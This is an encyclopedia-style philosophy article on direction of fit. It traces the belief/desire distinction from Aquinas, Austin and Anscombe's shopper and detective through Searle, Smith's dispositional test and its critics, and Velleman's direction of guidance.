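# Direction of Fit: Telling Belief-like States from Desire-like States

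## What is the difference between the two directions of fit?

In the philosophy of mind, direction of fit is a basic difference between states such as belief and states such as desire. Both kinds of state are about how things are or might be, and both can fail to match the world. When they don't match, the thing to change is the belief in the first case and the world in the second. Philosophers have used this difference to say what beliefs and desires are, to argue about whether a moral conviction can move anyone to act, and to explain how thinking about what is so differs from thinking about what to do. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe published the story from which most discussions start, and John Searle later made the phrase popular.

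Ana and Ben are downstairs in the same house. Ana believes that the bedroom window is open, and Ben wants it to be open, but it is closed. Ana is mistaken, and once she goes up and sees the window, she should stop believing that it is open. If she opened it instead, her belief would become true, but she would still have been wrong a minute earlier. Ben hasn't made a mistake, and the remedy for his unsatisfied desire is for somebody to open the window.

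In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call direction of fit a metaphor and state it as two prohibitions. It would be inappropriate to change the world to suit a belief, and wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated. Ben may have good reasons to stop wanting the window open (it has started to rain, or the neighbours are burning leaves), but the fact that the window is closed is not one of them.

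### Attitudes and their contents

Belief and desire are both propositional attitudes, which are states of mind directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The standard form for reporting a propositional attitude, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P the proposition, or content, of the attitude. Ana's belief and Ben's desire have the same content, that the bedroom window is open, and a third person could fear, doubt or suspect the same thing.

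Ana believes *that the window is open*, while Ben wants the window *to be open*. The two clauses differ in form, but they describe the same condition, which the world may or may not meet. In *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, Grano (2026) points out that many languages mark some such difference between the clauses that follow "believe" and those that follow "want", and he examines a proposal that the grammar reflects direction of fit.

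That condition determines both whether Ana's belief is true and whether Ben's desire is satisfied. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. If the window is open, the belief is true and the desire is satisfied. If it is closed, the belief is false and the desire is unsatisfied. Because the two states have the same content, the difference between them must lie in the attitude.

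Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, compares the remark "The office door is shut" with the order "Shut the office door!" On the usual view, which Archer doubts but grants for the sake of argument, both have the content that the office door is shut, which the speaker asserts in the first case and commands in the second. If the door is open, the remark is false, but the order is not; at worst, someone has failed to obey it. Beliefs are like assertions in this respect, and desires are like commands.

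A desire can be unsatisfied without being mistaken, though it can still be criticized. Ben's desire may be wasteful if the heating is on, or selfish if Ana has a cold. It may also rest on a mistake, if he wants the window open because he thinks he smells gas and there is no gas. But that mistake is in his belief about the gas, and none of these criticisms depends on whether the window is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that someone who desires a thing that is not so has not erred *in the same way* as someone who believes it.

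Ordinary usage supports this distinction. "Pat correctly believed that the meeting would begin soon" sounds normal and conveys that the meeting did begin soon, but "Pat correctly wanted the meeting to begin soon" sounds odd. Grano observes that calling a desire correct has nothing to do with whether its content is true. He takes this test from the philosopher Friederike Moltmann, who defines direction of fit in terms of correctness.

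### The two directions and their labels

A state has a mind-to-world direction of fit if the state should change when it and the world do not match. It has a world-to-mind direction of fit if the world should change instead. Archer calls this the standard analysis and explains it as a burden on the person, who has to bring her beliefs into line with the world and the world into line with her desires. Philosophers usually place believing, suspecting, expecting and perceiving on the mind-to-world side, and desiring, wishing, hoping and intending on the world-to-mind side, though some of these placements are disputed.

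The labels are easy to misread as directions of causation, and anyone who reads them that way will get both backwards. "Mind-to-world", the label for belief, is short for "the mind is to fit the world". But the hyphens look like an arrow from cause to effect, so the label seems to describe a state of mind that changes the world, as Ben's desire does when it gets him up the stairs to open the window. In a simple case of belief, the world affects the mind. Light from an open window reaches someone's eyes and produces the belief that the window is open.

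Frost (2012) warns of this confusion in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. To avoid it, he uses two terms coined by the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone and common in the literature, "thetic" for mind-to-world and "telic" for world-to-mind. A reader who prefers the plainer labels can add the missing verb to get "mind-to-fit-world" and "world-to-fit-mind".

| | Belief that the window is open | Desire that the window be open |
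| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of fit | mind-to-world | world-to-mind |
| What is to fit what | the mind is to fit the world | the world is to fit the mind |
| If the window is open | the belief is true | the desire is satisfied |
| If the window is closed | the belief is false, and a mistake | the desire is unsatisfied, but no mistake |
| What is then to change | the belief | the window |
| Causation in a simple successful case | the open window causes the belief | the desire causes someone to open the window |

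### Descriptive and normative accounts

The phrase "is to change" could mean that the belief, or the window, generally does change in such a case, or that it ought to. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, separate these two readings before criticising both. On the descriptive reading, beliefs and desires play different functional roles, while on the normative reading, different requirements govern them, whatever role they play in a particular person.

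A functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that makes a state the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers, but counts as a hard drive because of what it does when a computer prompts it. Belief has typical causes, as when looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that the shirt is red. It also has typical effects. A belief that some action would bring about a result, together with a desire for that result and no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to act. The encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009) illustrates the pattern for desire with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she doesn't, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it. These are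 only tendencies, so someone can crave a mango and still stay at home because the shop is too far away.

On a descriptive account, direction of fit lies somewhere in these patterns. For instance, it might consist in the fact that when Ana and Ben see the closed window, her belief tends to disappear, while his desire tends to persist and lead him to open it. A normative account concerns what Ana ought to do, or what would count as a mistake. She ought to give up her belief, but Ben is under no similar demand to give up his desire. Frost notes that a philosopher's vocabulary is usually a good guide to which kind of account they are giving. Descriptive accounts are put in terms of causes and dispositions, while normative accounts are put in terms of responsibility and what ought to fit what.

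The two kinds of account usually agree, because people mostly drop beliefs that they can see are false. They can disagree if Ana stares at the closed window and keeps insisting that it is open. On a normative account, her state can be as much a belief as any other, though a bad one. A descriptive account has to explain why her state is a belief when it does not behave as beliefs typically do, perhaps by pointing to its other effects, such as her putting on a jumper against the draught and telling Ben not to bother going up.

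### What the distinction is for

Philosophers have given the distinction three jobs, and the jobs do not all ask the same of it.

The most modest use of the distinction is to sort mental states that have propositional contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of states that resemble desire include wishing never to have been born, preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin and having world conquest as one's goal. Philosophers dispute whether these are fundamentally one kind of state. Direction of fit lets us group them because in each case the person wants the world to be a certain way and is not describing it as being that way. This picture of the mind has spread well beyond philosophy. Lauria and Deonna find it central to the main economic models of decision-making, which typically use one set of numbers for how likely an agent thinks each outcome is and another for how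 much she wants it. When the distinction is used only for sorting, it does little harm if a few states fit both categories or neither.

A more ambitious use is to support the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that a separate desire is always needed. Law writes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that a person may believe anything but will have no motivation to act without a desire. Suppose Ana becomes convinced that she ought to visit a sick neighbour. If the Humean theory is right, this conviction, so far as it is a belief, cannot move her to go. She must also want something, perhaps to do what she ought or for the neighbour to have company.

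Schueler (2013), in *Direction of Fit*, describes some philosophers' hope that a plausible explanation of the two directions would provide a foundation for Hume's claim. To act is to set about changing the world, and a state that is only supposed to fit the world seems the wrong sort of state to start that. Even a single state with both directions of fit would matter a great deal here, because it might be a belief that motivates people without help. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, philosophers often use "desire" in a technical sense that covers any state that motivates. In that sense, motivation requires desire by definition. The Humean theory is a substantial claim only if "desire" means something more specific, and direction of fit has been the favourite candidate for what that is.

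The most ambitious use of direction of fit is to explain how practical thought differs from theoretical thought. Frost roughly describes theoretical thought as aiming to reflect the world as it is, was or will be, and practical thought as aiming to get things done. If Ana feels a draught and concludes that the window must be open, her reasoning ends in a belief, whereas if Ben finds the room stuffy and decides to open the window, his reasoning ends in an intention. We could then classify reasoning as theoretical or practical by the direction of fit of the state it ends in. Knowledge might divide in the same way. If knowledge is a non-accidental agreement between a thought and its object, then the thought would be a belief in theoretical knowledge and an intention in practical knowledge, as when Ben knows what he is doing because he is doing what he set out to do.

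To explain why there are two fundamental kinds of thought and no third, the two directions of fit must be a single relation taken in opposite orders, not just any difference between beliefs and desires. In belief the mind is to fit the world, and in desire the world is to fit the mind. A relation between two things can run in only two orders, which would rule out a third kind of thought. Frost sets out this explanation at length, then argues that no theory of direction of fit can provide it.

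## Where did the idea come from?

The idea that a mind and a thing can match in two opposite ways is almost seven hundred years older than the phrase "direction of fit". In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas defines truth as an agreement between mind and thing, and says that either can be the measure of the other. Usually the thing is the measure. If someone thinks a bridge has three arches and it has four, her opinion is wrong. But a builder's design comes before the bridge and is its measure, so if he planned three arches and built four, the fault is in the bridge. Aquinas's own example is a work of art, which people call true when it accords with the artist's art. He uses it to explain how God's justice can be a kind of truth, since just works relate to the law as works of art relate to art.

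Aquinas also connects being the measure with being the cause. A mind that measures a thing makes it, while a mind that takes its measure from things gets its knowledge from them. Later philosophers separated these two ideas, with descriptive accounts of direction of fit developing the one about causes and normative accounts developing the one about standards. Unlike most of his successors, Aquinas calls both kinds of agreement truth. He also bases the second kind, in which things agree with the mind, on the making of things, which is closer to intending than to wanting.

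### Austin's nut and bolt

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied what people do with words, coined the phrase "direction of fit" in *How to Talk* (1953) for a different purpose. He wanted to know whether describing a thing as a rhombus, calling it a rhombus and stating that it is one are the same act. He imagined a simple world that contains numbered items, each of exactly one type, and whose inhabitants speak a language in which every sentence has the form "1227 is a rhombus". He argued that even there, a speaker can use the same sentence to do four different things.

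Austin used "direction of fit" for the difference between fitting a name to an item and fitting an item to a name. If somebody hands a speaker item 1227 and asks what it is, the speaker looks for a name and finds "rhombus". If somebody asks for a rhombus, the speaker looks through the items and finds 1227. Both searches end in the same sentence, "1227 is a rhombus", but they differ in direction, as fitting a nut with a bolt differs from fitting a bolt with a nut. The English word "identify" covers both. A biologist can identify a specimen as a daphnia (a water flea) or identify the daphnia on a crowded slide.

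Austin's other distinction, the "onus of match", concerns whether the name or the item is open to question while the other is taken as settled. A speaker who calls a colour patch magenta and then takes it back may have seen the colour correctly but had the wrong idea of magenta. The onus is then on the sense of the name. If he knew exactly what magenta is but misjudged the patch, the onus is on the item. Similes are one-sided in the same way. "A is like B" is a bad simile if A lacks the features of B, but B can lack some features of A.

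The two distinctions together give the four acts.

| Austin's term | The speaker starts with | The speaker supplies | What is open to question | A mistake comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing | an item | a name | whether the name's sense suits the item | misunderstanding the name |
| Stating | an item | a name | whether the item is as the name requires | misperceiving the item |
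| Instancing | a name | an item | whether the name's sense suits the item | misunderstanding the name |
| Casting | a name | an item | whether the item is as the name requires | misperceiving the item |

They also differ when the sentence contains "not". A speaker who says that item 1229 is not a rhombus may be stating something about it or offering it as a counter-instance, but he has not identified it, because he hasn't said what it is.

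All four acts are assertions. If the sentence "1227 is a rhombus" is wrong, the speaker should withdraw it, whichever of the four he was doing, and nobody would reshape item 1227 to match it. So all four have the same direction of fit in today's sense. Austin's onus of match is in some ways closer to the modern idea, because it locates a mistake on one side or the other, though for him the mistake is always the speaker's misjudgement.

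### The shopper and the detective

The modern idea comes from section 32 of *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), a short book on action. Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose the man's list includes butter but he picks up margarine, and the detective, standing too far away, writes down "butter". The two lists now have the same words on them, and neither matches what is in the basket.

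The mismatch is the same in both cases, but the detective's mistake is in his record, and he can correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". The shopper's mistake is in what he did. If his wife pointed it out, he would have to go back to the shop, because changing the word on the list would not correct what he did.

The list can be the man's own or one his wife gave him. If he wrote it, it expresses his intention, and if she did, it is an order. Anscombe says that an order and an intention share a relation to the man's purchases that the record lacks. If the list and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the man's performance. She doesn't mention desire in the story, and she never used the phrase "direction of fit".

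Anscombe also attaches a condition to her answer. The mistake is in the performance if the disagreement, "and this alone", constitutes a mistake. According to Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, almost everyone has overlooked these words, which strongly suggest that a person who acts can go wrong in other ways too, such as by having a faulty plan. Frost points to another of Anscombe's cases, in which a man in Oxford sets out to buy tackle for catching sharks. He comes home without it, but we would not call this a mistake in performance, because no shop in Oxford sells any. So an unfulfilled intention does not always mean that somebody has done something wrong.

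A shopper who buys margarine may have misread the label, in which case his mistake in performance comes from an ordinary false belief. Anscombe wanted a case without that complication. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, quotes her next example after the shopping list, in which someone says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Borrowing a phrase from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus, Anscombe says that the mistake here is "not one of judgment but of performance". We say that the action was a mistake because it did not accord with the words, rather than that the words were a mistake because they misdescribed the action. As Frost notes, the example works best if the person knows which button is which and is merely clumsy.

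### From speech acts to states of mind

John Searle's "A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts" (1975) connected the phrase "direction of fit" with Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective. An illocutionary act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, ordering, promising or apologising. Searle sorted these acts into a few basic classes, using direction of fit as one of his main criteria. Some utterances are supposed to match the world, while for others the world is supposed to match the utterance, and he thought Anscombe's story illustrated this difference best. He used the detective's list as the model for statements and the shopper's list as the model for orders and promises.

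Searle and Daniel Vanderveken later recognised four directions of fit in language, and held that there could be no others. "The meeting ended at four" has a word-to-world direction, because the speaker succeeds if the words match a fact that doesn't depend on them. "End the meeting by four" has a world-to-word direction, because the speaker succeeds if someone makes the world match the words. A promise to end the meeting by four has the same direction as the order, although the speaker rather than the hearer has to act.

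Searle called utterances with a double direction of fit "declarations". When the person chairing a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", her words change the world by representing it as already changed. A visitor who said the same words would not adjourn the meeting, because declarations usually depend on an institution that gives the speaker the power to make them. Weddings, resignations and declarations of war work the same way. Critics have questioned whether one representation can fit in both directions.

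The last direction of fit is the empty one. Someone who says "I'm sorry the meeting ran so late" takes it for granted that the meeting ran late. She is not trying to inform anyone of this, and she can't do anything about it now. Her words match the world if the meeting did run late, but she doesn't say them to achieve that match.

Because beliefs resemble statements and desires resemble orders, the idea extended easily to states of mind. Mark Platts contrasted belief with desire in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), in a passage that Frost quotes in full. He credited Anscombe with a distinction between two kinds of mental state, and gave factual belief as the prime example of one kind and desire as a prime example of the other. For Platts, beliefs aim at the true, so falsity is "a decisive failing" in a belief, and people should discard false beliefs. Desires aim at realisation, and an unrealised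 desire has not yet failed in any way. The world, he wrote, "crudely, should be changed to fit our desires, not vice versa".

The word "crudely" is a real reservation. Nobody thinks that the world should change to suit every passing wish, and Platts did not say what the less crude version would be. He also doubted that the distinction cleanly separates the two kinds of state, because he suspected that all desires involve elements of belief. If so, no desire has only the world-to-mind direction. Many philosophers have taken their formulation of direction of fit from this passage, but Platts himself was not convinced that they could rely on it for much.

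Searle applied the idea to the mind in *Intentionality* (1983), with fewer doubts. He explained direction of fit as "responsibility for fitting". If a belief is false, the fault is with the belief, since the believer can put matters right simply by changing her mind. A person with an unsatisfied desire or an unfulfilled intention cannot put things right that way. Someone who wants a holiday, for example, does not get one by ceasing to want it. In such cases, Searle wrote, it is "so to speak, the fault of the world". He took the notion to be primitive and impossible to analyse in other terms, so he did not try to say what kind of fault or responsibility this is.

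He did offer a comparison, which Kissine (2007) quotes in *Direction of Fit* and finds unhelpful. When Cinderella goes to buy shoes, she takes the size of her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Austin's nut and bolt example has the same structure. Neither character reshapes a foot or a shoe, and neither makes a mistake if the search fails. The comparison therefore leaves out what was distinctive in Anscombe's story, the difference in where the mistake lies.

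Kissine objects that the idea of something "given" becomes obscure when we think about the future. Suppose one farmer believes it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and the day is dry. In both cases the weather did not match what the farmer had in mind. The first farmer was surely wrong and the second merely unlucky, but saying that the belief is responsible in one case and the world in the other only repeats this verdict as a metaphor. Kissine grants that Searle has described how rational people react to the two kinds of disappointment, but thinks Searle has not explained the difference between them.

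### What was Anscombe comparing?

Anscombe's idea had changed in two ways by the time it reached Platts and Searle. Desires had joined or replaced intentions and orders, and the fault she found in the man's performance had become a fault, so to speak, in the world. Both changes matter. Frost gives the example of a person who has a passing, unwelcome desire to murder someone out of curiosity and does nothing about it. The desire goes unfulfilled, but the person has made no mistake in performance. He could make one only if he decided to act on the desire and then bungled it. Intending to do something can set a standard for what a person does, but merely wanting it does not.

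Most philosophers have nevertheless read the story as a comparison between two kinds of mental state. On this reading, as Miracchi and Carter describe it, the shopper succeeds when the world fits his mind, and the detective succeeds when his mind fits the world. The shopper's list stands for a desire or intention and the detective's for a belief, and the story shows that these states have opposite directions of fit.

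Frost rejects this reading in the 2012 thesis and again in a 2014 article. Frost also argues against theories of direction of fit, but this claim about Anscombe could be right even if one of those theories is true. In the story, the things that can be mistaken are a record and a performance. Frost takes the record to stand for a belief, which is a state, but a performance is an event. So the counterpart of a false belief is a botched action, such as buying margarine when one meant to buy butter, rather than an unfulfilled desire or intention. Both are mistakes because they fall short of a standard. The standard for the belief is truth, and the standard for the action is set by the shopper's intention, which is not itself mistaken.

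The passage gives the usual reading some support. Anscombe asks how the order and the intention are related to what happens, and how the record is related to it, and she says that the relations differ. Frost accepts that she contrasts two relations, but points out that she never presents one as the mirror image of the other or puts the contrast in terms of mind and world. A later summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* stays closer to her words. It compares the relation between practical thought and action to the one between the shopping list and the contents of the basket, and adds that the difference is in direction of fit, "as it is now called".

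The surrounding sections support Frost. In the summaries Anscombe wrote for her table of contents, the story is part of an inquiry into how people know what they are doing, and she does not try to classify states of mind. A person can usually say what he is doing without looking to see (section 28). Anscombe rejects the tempting view that he knows only his intention in this way and must observe what is actually happening (section 29). She argues that it is wrong to push the real intention back to something that sets the movements going (section 30). She then considers whether a statement of what one is doing resembles an order, which can go unfulfilled without being false (section 31). She finds the comparison inadequate as a solution, and the shopping list follows. She ends the section by asking whether there is such a thing as practical knowledge in the ancient and medieval sense.

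One of Anscombe's examples from section 31 clarifies the comparison with orders. A man is pumping poisoned water into a house and says that he is poisoning the inhabitants. Teichman reports Anscombe's view that the way to contradict him is to say "You won't, for I'm going to stop you", and not "You aren't, in fact". The first reply opposes what the man is doing, as one might countermand an order, while the second would treat his remark as a report. Both replies are about the poisoning and hardly concern his state of mind.

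Elsewhere in the book she says that to call an action intentional is not to mention an extra feature it had at the time (section 19), and that the word "intentional" relates to "a form of description of events" (section 47). Some of her readers go further than Frost. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, a collection of essays on the book, describes an interpretation on which she denies that intention is a state at all. On this reading, to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it. If that is right, she can hardly have been comparing two kinds of state, since she thought only one of the things being compared was a state. This interpretation is contested, but the case against the usual reading doesn't depend on it.

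The best evidence for a symmetrical contrast in Anscombe is in section 48, where she takes over Aquinas's formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge is "derived from the objects known". The order of dependence between knowledge and its object does seem to be reversed here. But the formula contrasts two kinds of knowledge, and a desire is not knowledge. Teichman explains that Anscombe also applies the formula only when someone is actually carrying out an intention. When the shopper buys butter as he meant to, his knowledge of what he is doing is the cause of what he does, but the formula no longer holds if he picks up margarine by mistake, which is the kind of mismatch that direction of fit was later supposed to explain.

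Frost therefore has good grounds for denying that Anscombe defined belief and desire by mirror-image forms of a shared property. It is less certain that Anscombe meant to pair belief with action. The detective's record is a piece of writing, not a belief, and making it is also a performance. If he recognises the margarine but writes "butter" out of habit, the mistake is in the record, as Anscombe says, but it is a mistake of performance, not of judgement. Frost admits that the example is unhelpful in this respect, and replaces Anscombe's "mistake in judgment" with "mistaken belief" to keep the two kinds of mistake apart. Pairing a state, belief, with an event, action, is a reasonable development of what Anscombe wrote. It also has the advantage of preserving her view that when the shopper comes home with margarine, the fault lies in what he did in the shop, not in his list or the world.

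## Can the difference be defined by how each state responds to evidence?

Platts and Searle explained the two directions of fit by saying what should change or where the fault lies, but neither said what kind of "should" or fault he meant. Michael Smith tried to avoid both notions. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), he described the two directions by what beliefs and desires tend to do when things look different from what the person believes or wants. According to Frost, Smith's theory of direction of fit is the most cited and the most criticized.

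### Smith's test

Smith considers what would happen to a state directed at some proposition p if the person had a perception with the content that not-p. A belief tends to disappear, while a desire tends to last and disposes the person to make p true. Ana's belief and Ben's desire about the bedroom window follow this pattern when they go upstairs and the window looks closed.

The definition also applies to people who never look, because it concerns what would happen if they did. Smith calls this relation counterfactual dependence. Ana may stay downstairs and keep her false belief, but it would tend to disappear if she saw the window. Similarly, a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Smith adds that the definition is rough and captures only part of the difference between the functional roles of belief and desire.

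Smith used the definition to argue for the Humean theory of motivation, which is about motivating reasons, the reasons for which people in fact act. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, someone keeps standing on another person's foot. He has a good reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying is his desire to hurt the other person, together with his belief that standing there hurts them. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and that having a goal is being in a state that the world is to fit. His definition is meant to show that only desires are states of this kind, which would mean that every motivating reason includes a desire.

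The definition mentions a perception because facts alone do not remove beliefs. The window has been closed all morning without changing what Ana thinks. Sobel and Copp call the belief or desire the "background state" and the perception the "introduced state". Most of their criticism concerns the introduced state.

### Sobel and Copp's dilemma

Smith is trying to explain what a desire is, so he cannot assume that we already know how to tell desires from beliefs. He therefore cannot say that Ana's belief disappears when she comes to believe that the window is closed. He also cannot say that it disappears when she perceives *that* the window is closed, because we would describe her that way only if she believed it. Sobel and Copp think this is why he chose the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p". A person can have a perception with the content that the road is wet while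 taking it to be an illusion.

Perceiving an object or event would not serve his purpose either. Oedipus can see his mother enter the room and still believe that she is somewhere else, because he doesn't know that this woman is his mother. The introduced state can conflict with a belief only if its content is a proposition.

But a perception that the person can dismiss may have no effect on her beliefs. On a hot day, a dry road often looks wet. An experienced driver who sees this has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but still believes that it is dry. If the introduced state is or includes a belief, Smith's definition is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, the definition gives the wrong result whenever someone distrusts the appearance.

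A defender of Smith could insist that the driver's belief that the road is dry must have at least a slight tendency to disappear, since otherwise it would be hard to say what gives her perception the content that the road is wet. Sobel and Copp answer that she has no such tendency. This is too quick, because something can have a tendency that never shows. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive a fall. The driver's belief might likewise have a tendency to disappear when she sees an apparent puddle, which would show if she knew nothing about hot roads. But the defender must then say what stops the belief from disappearing, and the answer is the driver's belief that the puddle is an illusion, so the definition of belief now refers to belief.

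Sobel and Copp try two repairs on Smith's behalf. One requires that the perception count as evidence that not-p. But the perception will have this effect only if the driver herself takes it as evidence. This repair is circular too, because to take something as evidence against p is to believe that it counts against p.

The other, more ingenious repair specifies only the content of the introduced state, not-p, and leaves open what kind of state it is. A belief that p tends to disappear when the belief that not-p arises, but a desire that p seems able to survive any state with that content. It survives the belief that not-p, and it can survive a desire that not-p, because people often have conflicting desires. If so, any state that tends to give way to some state with the opposite content would be a belief, and we could establish this without first sorting the introduced states into beliefs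 and desires.

But there are more than two kinds of state. If someone intends to visit Paris and then acquires a desire not to, her intention has some tendency to disappear, but that doesn't make it a belief. Desires can disappear in this way too. Someone who has long wanted to see Paris may become settled and content with never having seen it, and the desire then tends to fade.

How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Sobel and Copp report that Humberstone did not think Smith was analysing the concept of belief, in which case the definition could mention belief without harm. They disagree, because Smith says that he is explaining what desires are. Functionalists also have a standard reply to charges of circularity. They often define several mental states together, by their relations to perception, behaviour and one another, so the descriptions of belief and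 desire can each mention the other. Smith could say the same, but he would then be distinguishing belief from desire by a large network of relations, and the response to a contrary perception would be only a small part of it.

### Beliefs and desires that fail the test

Apart from the problem of circularity, some ordinary beliefs persist when Smith's definition implies that they should disappear. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain even though he sees enormous black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain. Nicole remains sure that God exists, although she grants that the existence of evil makes it appear otherwise. Frost gives a more sympathetic example, in which a person who has long trusted a friend sees signs of the friend's guilt and looks first for reasons to doubt them.

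Sobel and Copp ask whether we must say that Fred and Nicole do not believe these things and merely wish they were true. Smith's account does not quite commit him to that, because he holds that a desire also disposes a person to bring about what he desires, and Fred is doing nothing to keep the rain off. Fred's state therefore fails both parts of the test and counts as neither a belief nor a desire. That is still the wrong answer, because Fred, who will leave his umbrella at home, plainly believes that it won't rain.

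Beliefs in necessary truths are harder for Smith to explain, because they need not involve any stubbornness. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. If he counted two pairs of apples and got five, he would conclude that he had miscounted. Smith could say that Fred's belief has the usual tendency but that his obstinacy suppresses it. This is difficult to say about Jim, since he is being perfectly reasonable and no perception seems fit to trigger the tendency.

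Desires can fail the test by disappearing too easily. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but she tends to drop any team that starts losing. When she sees that the 49ers are doing badly, she stops wanting them to do well, just as she would stop believing that they were doing well. One might reply that she really wants to support whichever team is winning. Sobel and Copp answer that she can satisfy that desire only by forming another, that a particular team win. While she supports the 49ers, she does want them to win, even if only briefly.

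Frost has a simpler case, in which a person wants a car to be red *now*. When she sees that it is blue, she can do nothing to satisfy the desire, and it tends to lapse. She may start wanting the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire, just as believing it will be red soon is different from believing it is red now. The case also explains why the story of Ben and the window doesn't raise this problem. He wants the window to be open in the next few minutes, and seeing that it is closed now doesn't show that he can't have what he wants.

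In a footnote to *The Moral Problem*, Smith suggests handling some problematic desires by looking at how people bet. Someone who desires that p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as a prize. Sobel and Copp consider whether this would also help with their cases. Sue might show her desire by being willing to buy such a ticket, even if the desire would not survive a bad first half. Fred's belief that it will be dry would not by itself give him a reason to pay for a chance of dry weather.

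They reply that a lottery cannot award everything people want. Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a prize in which someone declared them the winners would not give her that. We often want a result because somebody has earned it, and then it makes no sense to suppose we could win what we want in a draw. In other cases we think nobody has the power to award the prize.

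A defender of Smith's account could replace the lottery with an example that keeps the contest fair. Perhaps Sue would help pay for a better coach. This seems a reasonable sign that she wants the team to win, but it is evidence of what she would do to help them win, not of how her state responds when they appear to be losing. The more Smith relies on betting and similar behaviour, the less his account depends on its original contrast between how beliefs and desires respond to evidence.

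### Two directions or two bundles?

Frost finds a related weakness in Smith's definitions. Smith defines belief by one tendency, to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, and desire by two, to survive such a perception and to move the person to act. Disappearing and surviving are opposites, but moving someone to act is not the opposite of either. So even if no state could meet both definitions, Smith has not ruled out a supposed state that disappears like a belief and motivates like a desire, which philosophers call a "besire".

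Smith was not committed to the simple test. In another footnote, he says that talk of direction of fit is often too loose for the task, and he recommends talking directly about patterns of dispositions. When he uses the phrase, he asks readers to take it to mean "whole packages of dispositions constitutive of desiring and believing".

This is a good answer to the counterexamples, because if belief is a package of dispositions, no single one has to be present in every case. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 resists every appearance to the contrary, but he relies on it when he checks his change and works out other sums. Sue's desire is fickle, but while it lasts she cheers, worries and hopes for injuries on the other side. Sobel and Copp think that a plausible functionalism would distinguish belief from desire by broad differences in role, including their roles in inference. But they object that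 none of this amounts to a difference in *direction*.

Frost agrees, and argues that Smith has in effect stopped offering a theory of direction of fit. There are infinitely many possible bundles of dispositions, so nothing about bundles themselves explains why there are exactly two basic kinds of state, let alone two that mirror each other. A defender might say that most of these bundles would be useless to a living creature, and that the states of real people and animals cluster around two of them. That could well be true, but then the number of kinds would depend on facts about creatures and their needs, and further research might find a third cluster or show that one of the two should be split.

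Whether this matters depends on what the distinction is for. Two bundles are enough to sort most mental states. They might also be enough for the Humean theory, if someone could show that no single state combines the motivating part of one bundle with the belief-like part of the other. But they cannot explain why there are exactly two kinds of thought, theoretical and practical, because that explanation requires a single relation that can hold in only two orders.

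### Velleman's direction of guidance

David Velleman describes a causal contrast that has this form. In work he collected in 2000, he says that belief and choice differ in "direction of guidance". What a belief represents causes the belief, while a choice causes what it represents. For example, Ana believes that the window is open because it is open, and it is open because Ben chose to open it. The same relation, causation, runs from world to mind in belief and from mind to world in choice.

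Velleman uses "direction of fit" for a different distinction, between regarding a proposition as true and regarding it as something to be made true. He applies it to musings and fantasies as well as to beliefs and desires. But Frost argues that the direction of guidance is much closer to what other philosophers have meant by "direction of fit", and tests it as a rival to Smith's account.

Velleman's causal contrast is limited because it describes only cases in which the belief is true or the choice succeeds. When Ana believes that the window is open but it is closed, no open window causes her belief. When Ben chooses to open it but finds it stuck, his choice does not cause it to be open. Philosophers introduced direction of fit to explain what is wrong in such cases of mismatch, yet the causal relation that Velleman describes is missing from both.

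Beliefs about the future, even true ones, are a problem for the claim that what a belief represents causes the belief. Tomorrow's rain cannot cause anyone to believe today that it will rain tomorrow, unless effects can come before their causes. A natural revision is to allow a common cause, such as a weather front that will bring the rain and has already brought the clouds the believer sees. This revision gives up the original claim, because the front causes the belief but the belief is about the rain.

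Mathematical beliefs lack this common cause. Someone may believe that 17 is prime because a teacher told her so or because she tried dividing it by smaller numbers. The teacher or the calculation can cause her belief, but the claim that the number 17 itself caused it would require a controversial theory of numbers.

Self-fulfilling beliefs are also a problem, because they cause what they represent, as choices are supposed to do. Frost mentions the belief that one is a failure and the belief that a relationship isn't working. Another set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an insomniac who realises that his belief that he won't fall asleep is keeping him awake. We would not say that he intends to stay awake. The notes add that calling his state an intention would be much more plausible if a desire to stay awake motivated the belief. But a definition that relied on this would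 have to use the concept of desire, so it could not explain the difference between belief-like and desire-like states from scratch.

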